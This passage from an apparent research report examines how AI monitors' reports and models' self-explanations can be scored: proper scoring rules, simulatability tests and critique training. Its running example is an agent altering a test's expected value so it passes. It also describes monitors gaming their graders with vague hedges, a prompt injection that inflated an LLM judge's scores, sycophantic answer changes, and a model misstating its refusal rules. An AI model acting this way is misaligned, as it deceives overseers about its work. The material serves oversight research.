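The range from 0% to 100%, which amounts to "no idea", shows why. If a monitor honestly has no idea, saying so must score at least as well as stating 60% would when the true probability is 60%. But if it honestly believes 60%, saying 60% must score at least as well as saying "no idea". The two reports must therefore have equal expected scores at 60%, and the same argument works for every other probability. Plotted against the true probability, the expected score of "no idea" is a straight line, because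 it averages two fixed scores, one for each outcome. Under a rule that strictly rewards honest single numbers, the expected score of an honest number curves upwards, so it can't equal the expected score of "no idea" at every probability.

A grader therefore has to favour someone. Singh and colleagues report that earlier work found that attempts to get around the problem can reward false precision. Rewarding wide ranges generously would bring back the incentive to be vague.

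They reply that the monitor doesn't know how the reader will turn a range into a decision, but the reader can tell it. A cautious reader might assume the worst probability in the range, while another might take the average. If the reader announces the method and rewards the monitor with a share of the benefit from the decision, the monitor can compare its possible reports. But announcing a single method isn't enough, because a monitor that knows the reader will average 50% and 70% gets the same reward for reporting 60%. So the reader announces only the odds of using each method and picks one at random after seeing the report. Because any point in the range might determine the decision, the monitor now does strictly best by reporting both ends honestly.

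This works if the monitor judges its prospects by whichever method the reader draws. A model trained by reinforcement learning may not, because its rewards depend on how often its claims come true. Suppose 60% of a group of claims are true, and the grader applies the Brier score to a random point between the two ends of the range. A report of 50% to 70% gets an average penalty of 0.2433, while a flat 60% gets 0.24. The difference is small, but it always favours the narrower range, so training could gradually remove the imprecision that the rule was meant to reveal. The monitor could instead give its best single probability and state separately what it had read, for example that it saw the agent's summary but not the log. A grader can check that statement against the monitor's record.

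## Scoring a written report with a proper scoring rule

Report C states a probability that a proper scoring rule can use, but reports A and B contain only words. To score them, a grader can fix a list of questions, use a language model to infer each report's answers, and apply the rule to those answers. The monitor can still write freely, but only its answers to the fixed questions affect its score.

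### From prose to answers

In *Elicitation GPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) built such a method for university courses in which students review each other's homework. It scores each student's review against the instructor's review of the same homework.

1. A language model summarises the instructor's reviews of one assignment into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct.
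2. For each instructor review, the model marks every point as "agree", "disagree" or "not mentioned". Counting the marks gives each point's base rate.
3. The model marks the student's review in the same way.
4. A proper scoring rule compares the student's marks with the instructor's marks for the same homework.

The model only summarises texts and checks their contents, so it never has to judge whether the homework is correct or the review is good. If the instructor doesn't mention a point, Wu and Hartline assume the instructor found no fault there. For a monitor, human investigators' reports on similar sessions could replace the instructor's reviews.

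### The V-shaped rule

The rule in the last step is the one that Li and colleagues found best for rewarding effort in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*. It is called V-shaped because an honest reviewer's expected score, plotted against her belief, forms a V with its tip at the base rate. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, give a version for events with a base rate *b* of at most 50%. Silence always earns 1/2. Saying that the event happened earns 1 if it did and 1/2 − *b*/(2(1 − *b*)) if it didn't. Saying that it didn't happen earns 1/2 + *b*/(2(1 − *b*)) if that is right and 0 if it is wrong. (Wu and Hartline's printed formula swaps the two scores for wrong answers, which would make the rule improper.)

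If agents change an expected value in 2% of comparable sessions, the scores for that question are:

| What the report says | Value changed | Value not changed |
|---|---|---|
| It was changed | 1 | 0.49 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It was not changed | 0 | 0.51 |

The rule scores silence as if the monitor had reported the base rate. If a monitor has no information beyond the base rate, its expected score is 0.50 for any of the three answers, so guessing doesn't improve its expected score.

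Compared with silence, a correct accusation gains 0.50 and a false one loses 0.01. This is the confidence-target rule of Kalai and colleagues with the target set at the base rate, here 2%. A monitor that is only 10% sure should therefore make an unhedged accusation, because its expected score is 0.54, about 0.04 more than for silence. Wu and Hartline rule out such guesses by assuming that a reviewer either knows the answer or knows nothing beyond the base rate. That assumption fits their students, who rarely hedged, but it doesn't fit a monitor that is 70% confident.

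Wu and Hartline prove that a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't expect to score better than she would by writing nothing, whatever she writes and however badly the language model misreads it. Her text doesn't depend on which homework she was assigned, so the model turns it into the same marks every time. Under a proper rule, no fixed set of marks has a better expected score against a randomly chosen instructor review than the base rates do. Likewise, a monitor that attached "Some actions may warrant attention" to every session couldn't expect to score better than one that wrote nothing.

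### Averaging the questions or taking the maximum

A report answers many questions, so the grader has to combine the scores. Averaging them rewards coverage. Suppose three questions are each about an event with a base rate below 50%, and all three events happened. A report that says one of them happened and is silent on the other two averages (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67, while a report that says all three happened averages 1.

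The alternative is to score only the question on which the report's answer has the highest expected score. Both reports then earn 1, so the extra findings don't raise the score. Li and colleagues prove that this approach always provides at least an eighth of the strongest possible incentive to do the work.

Instructors seem to grade more like an average of Brier-type scores than a maximum of V-shaped scores. When Wu and Hartline applied both approaches to the students' numerical ratings in two algorithms courses, the average had correlations of 0.84 and 0.72 with the instructor's marks, compared with 0.44 and 0.49 for the maximum.

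### Agreement with human graders

Wu and Hartline tested the method with GPT-4 on 628 reviews by 59 students in three courses. Their most consistent version averaged V-shaped scores over only the two topics with the most summary points, to stop students from earning credit for easy remarks about things like length. The table shows how closely the student rankings from different scores agreed, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

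| Scores compared | Algorithms 1 | Algorithms 2 | Mechanism design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered average and instructor's score for the reviews | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 asked directly for a score, and instructor's score | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Filtered average and course grade | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 asked directly, and course grade | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Instructor's score for the reviews and course grade | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

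GPT-4's direct scores matched the instructor's scores better in the two algorithms courses, but the filtered average predicted course grades better in all three courses. The differences are uncertain. The mechanism design course had only 12 students, so a measured correlation of 0.63 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Course grades also include marks for peer review.

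The direct score was easy to manipulate. Wu and Hartline inserted a fake system instruction into the reviews to request a slightly higher score, and the average score rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though they had warned GPT-4 about such tricks in the prompt.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, found the same trade-off on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers. Of the metrics they compared, model judges agreed best with human ratings but were open to manipulation. One manipulation in the study rewrites firm claims as noncommittal ones, changing "the method is effective" to "the method may have some merit".

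Their most robust metric splits the reference text into single statements and uses a model to judge whether the candidate text supports each one. It then subtracts the candidate's score against a reference for an unrelated task. A generic sentence tends to support both references equally, so it adds almost nothing to the final score. Unlike the V-shaped rule, this metric doesn't need a separate count of base rates, because the unrelated reference shows what a text would score by being generic.

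### Fitting the rule to the grader's priorities

Wu and Hartline's average gives every summary point the same weight, though a wrong proof matters more than an untidy one. Lu and colleagues instead fit a separate rule for each point. Each rule has six numbers, one for each combination of the three possible marks and the two possible true values. An optimiser chooses the numbers that bring the total closest to the instructor's score while keeping every rule proper.

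They tested this on 516 reviews from the two algorithms courses, using Gemini 2.5 models to read the texts. The correlation with the instructor's score rose from 0.29 for the plain average to 0.72. These figures are for individual reviews, so they can't be compared with the student rankings in the table. The average squared error, on marks out of 10, fell from 9.5 to 1.7. Much of that fall comes from putting the scores on the instructor's scale, since giving every review the same mark would reduce the error to 3.7. With about 23 reviews per assignment and six numbers per point, some of the remaining gain may be overfitting.

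The fitted rules gave more weight to the correctness of the solution than to clarity. Fitting rules this way is one way to supply the relevance weights that a score against the base rate lacks. A developer could have investigators grade a few hundred monitor reports and fit the rules to those grades, without giving the monitor a reason to misstate what it found.

### Rewarding the writer for a reader's forecasts

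Marks of "agree" and "disagree" discard report C's 70%. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the uncertainty by asking a reader for probabilities. A writer model writes a paragraph on a topic. A reader sees the paragraph and a question about the topic, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The writer's reward is the log score of the reader's forecast. This reward is highest on average when the paragraph leads the reader to the probabilities that the writer's own knowledge supports. A vague paragraph scores badly because the reader can't extract an answer from it, and a confidently wrong one scores worse.

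Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, in four steps:

1. They took trivia questions with known answers and had a language model turn each into a request for a paragraph.
2. Llama wrote many paragraphs for each request, and another model merged them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim recurred. Llama then learned to imitate these merged paragraphs.
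3. They trained two small models to act as the reader. One lists the answers that a paragraph suggests, and the other gives each answer a probability.
4. They trained the writer by reinforcement learning on the log score of this reader's forecasts.

The reader assesses each answer separately, so its probabilities might not add up to 1. A writer could exploit this by getting the reader to assign a probability of 1 to each of several incompatible answers. To prevent that, Band and colleagues subtract from the reward a multiple of the gap between the total and 1. They prove that the resulting reward is strictly proper if the multiplier is greater than 1.

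The next table compares the result with the same base model trained by reinforcement learning to include the correct answer. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the reader's top answer was right, except for biographies, where it is the share of true claims.

| Test | Accuracy-trained: accuracy | Accuracy-trained: calibration error | Forecast-trained: accuracy | Forecast-trained: calibration error |
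|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated reader | 63.3% | 0.37 | 64.7% | 0.11 |
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% | 0.40 | 60.1% | 0.12 |
| Science exam questions | 56.1% | 0.44 | 56.9% | 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions | 38.0% | 0.62 | 38.9% | 0.34 |
| Biographies | 39.9% | 0.60 | 46.8% | 0.27 |

Readers of the accuracy-trained model's paragraphs were nearly always certain, so their calibration error roughly equaled their error rate. Training on forecasts removed most of that overconfidence on trivia and about half of it elsewhere, without lowering accuracy. The result with human readers is important because the writer had trained only with the small artificial reader. However, the readers were told to ignore what they already knew, which an engineer checking a monitor's report wouldn't do.

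The biographies show the limits of this reward. Even before reinforcement learning, the writer's biographies contained a larger share of true claims than the accuracy-trained model's. Band and colleagues attribute this to the writer making more claims that were less precise. For the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the accuracy-trained model wrote that he joined Williams in 1981, while the writer gave a 50% chance that he had designed cars for "teams like Williams, Benetton, and Lotus". The training reward would penalise vagueness about the answer to its trivia question but not in the rest of the paragraph, and the biography test counted vague claims as correct.

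### What reports A, B and C earn

Suppose that before the monitor writes its report, the grader fixes three questions about the session with the edited test: did the agent change `test_total.py`, did it change the expected value, and did it weaken the test so that code which failed before now passes? In comparable sessions, the answers are yes 30%, 2% and 5% of the time, respectively. These rates are hypothetical, and for simplicity we assume that every changed value weakens the test. A reader starts from these rates, reads the report and states new probabilities. The grader scores each new probability against its base rate, as in the previous section, and adds up the three scores.

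Report A gives the reader no reason to change any forecast. Suppose the reader of report B, "The agent might have tampered with tests", takes "might" to mean a 40% chance that the agent weakened the test. For report C, the reader adopts the 70% and uses base rates for the remaining 30%.

| Report | Reader's forecasts for the three questions | Score if the agent changed the value | Score if it only repaired the function |
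|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 2%, 5% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 56%, 16%, 40% | 4.8 | −1.1 |
| C | 79%, 70%, 71% | 7.2 | −3.6 |

If the monitor is 70% sure that the agent changed the value and otherwise expects a proper repair, its expected scores are 0 for report A, 3.0 for B and 4.0 for C. Because the questions overlap, the totals count largely the same discovery three times, but report A would score 0 however the grader corrected for that.

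A's score could differ from 0 if the sentence made the reader suspicious. Suppose the monitor writes it about every session and the reader raises the chance of a weakened test from 5% to 10%. The score on that question then averages −0.02, so the monitor would do better to write nothing. If the monitor wrote the sentence only after suspicious sessions, and the reader knew this, the sentence would carry some information and the monitor would rightly earn a small positive score.

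The V-shaped rule would also give A the same score as silence, but it would score B and C crudely. The language model must either count "might have tampered" as a yes or not. If it does, B and C each score as high on the question about weakening as a flat accusation would.

### When the grader misreads the report

According to Lu and colleagues, Wu and Hartline's method stays proper as long as the language model misreads a report's position on each question less than half the time. Frequent errors still make the scores much less useful. When Wu and Hartline replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, the filtered average's correlation with the instructor's score fell from 0.65 to 0.18 in one algorithms course and to 0.11 in the other. GPT-3.5 tended to scatter related points across different topics, so the filter kept the wrong ones. Current models read far better, but a monitor in training would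 write stranger texts than students do.

Xu and colleagues show that if their metric's average error is at most *ε* on every manipulated version of a text, no manipulation can raise the expected score by more than 2*ε*. But *ε* has to be at least as large as the average error on the worst manipulation, and a grader is likely to make its largest errors on texts unlike any it has seen.

A forecast read from a model's probabilities can also be misleading. In *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026), a model compresses a passage into a short note, answers questions from the note alone, and forecasts how many of 100 readers with only the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. A grader can always compute a forecast by comparing the probabilities of those five options, even if the model was more likely to write something else. The researchers therefore also record the total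 probability the model gives the five options. If that total were tiny, the computed forecast would be weak evidence of what the model expected.

### Questions missing from the list

A monitor gains nothing by reporting misconduct that no question covers, such as a password copied into a public file. Wu and Hartline's list contains only points that appeared in some instructor's review, and their filter drops the topics with the fewest points. That works for homework, where most mistakes are familiar, but a new kind of misconduct would appear in few past reports, so the filter would probably remove it.

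Adding questions after reading the monitor's report would let the monitor choose its own questions again. It is safer to write a long list of questions in advance, based on the task and the session record, and score the report on a random subset that the monitor can't predict. An investigator could review anything the list doesn't cover, but any finding from that review would need its own grade.

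### What readers take "likely" to mean

The score for report B depends on how the reader interprets "might". If the agent did change the value, B scores 3.1 with a reader who takes "might" to mean 20% and 5.8 with one who takes it to mean 60%. A monitor trained with a single reader would learn how that reader interprets such words, and other people might interpret them differently. Band and colleagues' results don't establish how serious this problem is, because their writer mostly used percentages.

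In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) represent each phrase by a spread of probabilities instead of a single one. The centre of the spread is the average interpretation, and its width shows how much readers disagree. They estimate how confident an answer sounds, correct that estimate using past answers, and look up phrases with a matching spread. A language model then rewrites the answer with those phrases. This cut calibration error by up to 58% on the kinds of questions used to fit the correction. The readers were three small language models, whose interpretations they checked against human judgements.

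Language models also have trouble turning numbers into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions and asked them to choose among seven terms from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually repeated their choice for the same input, but they didn't reliably use stronger words for higher probabilities. Supplying the key figures directly didn't fix this. The paper's measure also penalises models that leave some terms unused, so it doesn't show how far any one word was from the right number.

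A grader can discourage ambiguous words by picking the reader at random from several that interpret them differently. Suppose the monitor's honest probability is 40% and it writes "might", which half of the readers take as 20% and half as 60%. Its expected Brier score is then 0.28, worse than the 0.24 it would get by writing "40%" if every reader took the number at face value.

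## Grading an explanation by what it lets a reader predict

A grader can test an explanation of a model's behaviour by asking a reader to use it to predict what the model will do in new cases. This is useful because the real cause of a behaviour is usually unknown. For example, a grader can't check directly whether an agent changed a test because its prompt stressed speed. But that explanation implies that the agent would leave the test alone if the prompt didn't mention speed, so the grader can remove the mention of speed and run the agent again.

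### Predicting the answer to a changed input

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this test. In forward simulation, a reader uses an explanation to predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees one input, the model's output and the explanation, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) isolates the effect of the explanation by having the same reader predict twice. The reader first predicts from the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, then predicts again after seeing the explanation. The explanation gets credit only if the second prediction is better. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a two-phase test of this kind with both people and language models as readers.

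Suppose a model gives one of these accounts of when it refuses:

- "I refuse requests that could be unsafe."
- "I refuse to explain how to open a lock unless the user says it is theirs."

A reader has to predict how the model will respond to various requests about locks, and is right 60% of the time without any explanation. The first account doesn't help, because the reader still has to guess whether the model considers lock-picking unsafe. If the second is true, it might raise the reader's accuracy to 90%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) introduced a measure for this, the normalized simulatability gain:

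(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

The vague account scores 0 and the specific one scores (0.9 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.75. If the specific account were false and lowered accuracy to 45%, it would score −0.375, so inventing a precise rule scores worse than giving no explanation.

An explanation can pass the test even if the behaviour it describes isn't sensible. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". That is a poor policy, but if the model's explanation disclosed it, an auditor would know exactly where the model refuses too much and too little.

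### Training a model to admit what changed its answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read that reasoning for signs of misconduct. It often leaves out what actually decided the answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that lets another model predict the first model's answers to changed questions. Their main version works as follows:

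1. They add a hint to a question with two possible answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of them. The changed question is the same question without the hint.
2. The model answers both versions and writes out its reasoning.
3. A second model, the simulator, sees the hinted question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the version without the hint. It also makes a prediction without seeing the reasoning, as a baseline.
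4. If the simulator is wrong, the model rewrites its own reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely. The weight of each example depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator compared with the baseline.

The reward neither encourages nor discourages following hints. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and says she thinks it wasn't. The model agrees with her before and after training, but after training it first argues that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then writes that it will adjust its response "to align with your perspective".

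A model would get little reward for always saying that the hint changed its answer. The training hints changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 35% of questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The same explanation would therefore mislead the simulator about the other 65%.

Hase and Potts measured how well the simulator detected hints that had changed an answer. Its score was the geometric mean of the share of such hints it caught and the share of harmless hints it correctly left unflagged. Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator caught 12% of influential hints before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. Explaining the test to Qwen3-235B in its prompt also helped, but training raised the score by 25 points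 more than the best prompt did.

The improvement carried over to hints the model hadn't seen in training, but barely to hints that argued against an answer. In one experiment, the score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one.

The method also did much less for changes unrelated to hints. In a second version, a language model wrote related questions, for example by replacing "most" with "least". Simulator accuracy rose by about 2 points, but on two of the four datasets it rose because the model's answers had become easier to predict without the reasoning, not because the explanations had improved. Training on hints didn't transfer to these questions either, and the rewriting prompt had told the model to say that the hint influenced it. The large gains are therefore evidence that a model can learn to admit a kind of influence it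 has been trained to admit, which is much narrower than explaining itself in general.

Reinforcement learning alone took about five times as long as rewriting to reach the same score. It also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it at 133.

### Matching stated rules to behaviour

Self-CTRL asks a model for a general account of its behaviour and compares it with what the model does in separate conversations. Pres and colleagues first tried this with coins, where they could score the account exactly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads, and told it the probabilities of only 50 of them. For 40 of the others, they then had the model write down the probability of heads and rewarded it according to its own simulated flips. If the model had produced *h* heads and *t* tails and stated a probability *p*, it earned

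(*h* log *p* + *t* log(1 − *p*)) / (*h* + *t*).

This is the average log score, so the model does best by stating the share of heads it actually produces.

They used the last ten coins only for testing. The match between the model's stated probabilities and its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin. A model given the true probabilities of the 40 training coins reached 0.62. Ten coins is a small test, but the model evidently learned to describe its own behavior without being given the right descriptions.

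Refusals are harder to score because the explanation is in words. Pres and colleagues used 756 requests that test a model's safety rules, grouped into categories such as privacy or discrimination. In one conversation, the model stated in two or three sentences what it would and wouldn't write for a category. In another, it answered a request from that category. Eight jurors, all copies of the same model with prompts that gave them conflicting moral outlooks, then judged whether the answer followed the stated rule. The reward was their average probability of saying yes. Pres and colleagues expected the jurors to disagree about a vague rule such as "be respectful", which would lower its reward.

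The explanations were trained by comparing eight versions of the rule against one fixed answer. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then predicted whether the trained model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. The rules from the untrained model had a simulatability gain of −0.09, which means they slightly lowered Gemini's accuracy. After training, the gain was 0.81, which corresponds to an increase in Gemini's accuracy from about 73% without the rule to roughly 95% with it.

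In another test, Gemini read the model's rule and wrote new requests that the model should refuse. The model refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards, while still complying with 99% of the requests that its rule allowed. This result is less convincing, because the rule determines which requests Gemini writes, and a rule against only extreme requests is easy to follow. For instance, one rule from the trained model prohibited instructions for identity theft, and Gemini tested it by asking how to get someone's Social Security number. Pres and colleagues told Gemini to write requests close to the rule's boundary, but some of the rise may still come from rules with easier boundaries.

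The training reward has a similar weakness. In one request, a user asked which university applicants from minority backgrounds might struggle with "traditional values". The untrained model claimed to refuse discriminatory content but offered to help, and no juror accepted this as consistent. After explanation training, the model still helped, but its rule now excluded only things like suicide instructions and recipes for explosives, and all eight jurors approved. The new rule no longer contains a false promise, but a reader can't learn from it that the model will help to discriminate.

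Pres and colleagues had told the jurors to reject any rule irrelevant to the request. The new rule probably passed because it began by naming hate speech, which is close to the topic, and the answer broke none of the unrelated prohibitions that followed. The researchers had also tried asking the jurors to predict answers from the rule, but the predictions varied too little to train on. The jurors therefore judged only whether an answer satisfied the rule, which Pres and colleagues consider the method's biggest limitation.

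Vague rules also scored well when the data didn't distinguish them from precise ones. In early versions, the model tended to claim that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly every request in the training set, so vague and precise rules both fitted its behaviour, and training barely improved its explanations. The grader needs examples of both refusal and compliance to reward a precise account of when a model refuses.

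### When training changes the behaviour

A model can also become consistent by changing its behavior. Pres and colleagues tested this by keeping the rule fixed and rewarding answers that followed it. The model then complied with 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test, down from 15%. It also refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%, even though an extra reward discouraged unnecessary refusals.

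The rules became less useful to a reader. Gemini could now predict the model's behaviour 78.5% of the time without seeing the rule, because the model had moved towards a generic, cautious policy. Seeing the rule lowered Gemini's accuracy to about 72%, a gain of −0.29. Training both sides together gave a compromise, with a gain of 0.66 and a HarmBench failure rate of 3.5%.

Changing a model's behaviour to match its stated rule is welcome if the developer has read the rule and wants the model to follow it. If a model says it won't help with discrimination but does, the developer would presumably rather fix the behaviour than have the model withdraw the statement. But consistency alone doesn't make a rule worth following, since a model could consistently refuse every prompt containing "bomb", or refuse everything and say so.

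An auditor wants to know what the model already does, so a change in behaviour during the audit is unwelcome. Training could remove the mismatch on the sampled requests but leave it in rarer, unchecked cases. Pres and colleagues reduce this risk in explanation training by penalising changes to the model's answers. When an overseer explains a different model, the developer can avoid the problem more simply by training only the overseer.

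### Activation tools that did not help

The largest predictive test of explainers had a discouraging result. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and investigates its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the investigating agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused it. Each investigation costs about one to two dollars.

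Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims, each claiming that a specific edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed it by at most 15. A reader model received the conversation and the claim, and gave a probability that the claim was true. It could also query an activation oracle, use NLA descriptions, or use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into labelled features.

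The table shows how well three readers ranked 1,294 claims about Gemma, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Reader | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any reader's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. Changing the number of questions or the amount of output made no real difference for Opus.

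The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. A judge found that the NLA descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the reader could see in the conversation. An NLA description can therefore contain many specific details without stating what would change the model's behaviour.

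Sometimes the details were misleading. Gemma once looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned, because the name was a default setting in an unrelated tool. xQc is a famous streamer, and the NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the reader wrongly concluded that removing the default wouldn't matter.

The tools may still be useful despite these results, since they have helped auditors find secrets that researchers had trained into a model. In those audits, an unexpected concept in the activations can be enough to reveal the secret. In the conversations tested here, the cause was usually in the prompt, where the reader could already see it. The test also required causes that an edit could reveal, but auditors most need these tools for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model privately suspected a test. Still, auditors have little reason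 to trust a tool on questions with unknown answers if it can't improve predictions when the answers are known.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour, using the findings of the investigations as examples. The trained explanations helped weak readers predict the effects of edits but made strong readers' predictions worse, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B had to explain verdicts it had given after a user stated an opinion. Its explanations cited the user's opinion as the cause in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and in 82% of those where it hadn't. Although these explanations named a definite cause, they gave a reader almost no help in telling whether the opinion had changed a particular verdict.

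*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' explanations of their own decisions helped readers for every model it evaluated. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the difference comes from the tasks. The earlier work used decisions based on structured data, such as predicting heart disease from a patient's measurements, which are probably easier to explain than odd behaviour in open conversation.

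### Leaks and readers who already know

An explanation can pass a predictive test by giving the answer away. In forward simulation, reasoning that ends with "so the answer is B" lets a reader predict B without learning anything about the model. Changing the question prevents this, unless the explainer has seen the change and can list the right predictions without explaining anything. A grader should therefore choose the changed inputs after the explainer has finished, or keep them hidden from it. The wording of the test can also give away the answer. Karvonen and colleagues had a model describe each edit without showing it the result, so that the description couldn't hint at whether the edit had worked.

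The opposite problem is a reader that doesn't need the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models acting as readers can bypass explanations, especially if the reader resembles the model it is predicting. Hase and Potts addressed this in their second version by keeping only questions on which the reader and the model it was predicting disagreed about the correct answer, so the reader couldn't succeed by giving its own answer.

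Comparing each reader with its own baseline prevents an explanation from getting credit for what the reader already knew. But a gain of zero may then mean either that the explanation is empty or that the reader had nothing left to learn. A weaker reader has more room to improve, but its gain may not carry over to a stronger one. The explanations that Karvonen and colleagues trained helped weak readers and misled strong ones. A developer should probably choose a reader about as well informed as the people who will rely on the explanation. The developer can also give the reader an explanation from a different case. If it helps just as much, the reader isn't using the original explanation's content.

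### Rewarding reviewers for better revisions

A reviewer's criticism also implies a prediction that the work will improve if the author acts on it. For the edited test, "this change could be more robust" gives a coding agent nothing definite to do. A more useful comment is "You changed the expected total from 100 to 90, so restore it and fix the function", because the agent can act on it and a grader can then run the original test on the revised code.

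Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained reviewers in this way on mathematics problems. One model, the actor, answers a question, the reviewer criticises the answer, and the actor revises it. They first tried three rewards:

- 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
- The same reward minus 1 if the original answer was already correct.
- 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

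The first two rewards give the reviewer the same incentive, because the reviewer can't affect the original answer. Both made reviewers too cautious, so they spoiled fewer correct answers but didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. The third reward made reviewers too aggressive, so they fixed more wrong answers but risked spoiling more correct ones. Each reward made reviewers better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

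Xi and colleagues therefore trained the reviewer in two stages. In the first, it received a reward of 1 for correctly judging whether the original answer was right. In the second, it received 1 for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on a standard set of competition problems.

| Training of the reviewer | Final answers correct | Verdicts correct |
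|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 36.9% | n/a |
| Imitating example reviews | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Revision reward only (an earlier method, CTRL) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Rewarding verdicts is also flawed because a reviewer can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. If a solution goes wrong in its fifth step and the reviewer objects to the second, "incorrect" is still the right verdict. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a reviewer a reward of 0.7 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, because the steps of a criticism are hard to check. They trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a reviewer that guesses receives 0.35 on average, and each lucky guess reinforces whatever reasons came with it. They call this reward noisy and reduce the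 noise by sampling repeatedly.

Rewarding the revision tests the reasons a little better, since a mistaken objection is less likely to lead to the right correction. But a capable actor may find the real fault by itself, and the reviewer is then rewarded for useless advice. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for writing tasks, which have no answer key. A judge reads the instruction, the first draft, the criticism and the revision. It assesses whether the criticism identified a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, whether that aspect of the text improved, and whether the text still fits the instruction. The reviewer's reward is the judge's score from 1 to 10.

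The same actor revised the same drafts with different feedback to test whether the content of the criticism mattered. The drafts averaged 72.33 on a writing benchmark.

| Feedback given to the actor | Improvement after revision |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic criticism | +1.01 |
| Trained reviewer's criticism of a different draft | +0.55 |
| Trained reviewer's criticism of this draft | +2.78 |

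The actor improved its drafts by about the same amount with generic criticism as with no feedback, so the criticism added almost nothing. A reward based only on final quality would still have credited the reviewer with the whole +1.01 improvement. Reviewers trained on that reward reached +2.11, and those rewarded for criticism that merely looked good reached +1.90.

The full reward still depends on a model judge, gpt-oss-120b, though Claude Opus 4.8 picked the same best criticism for 89.5% of a sample of prompts. The reward also ties the reviewer to one actor's abilities. Kim and colleagues want this, because advice that an actor can't carry out won't improve its writing, but it can be a serious drawback for oversight. If a coding agent can't repair a security hole, a reviewer rewarded based on the agent's revisions gets little for reporting the hole and more for pointing out something the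 agent can fix.

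## Scoring claims whose truth is never established

Every score so far can be computed only after someone finds out whether the overseer was right. An overseer that reads thousands of sessions a day makes far more claims than investigators can check, and some claims, such as those about an agent's motive, may never be settled. A developer can check a random sample of claims or compare the reports of several overseers.

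### Random audits

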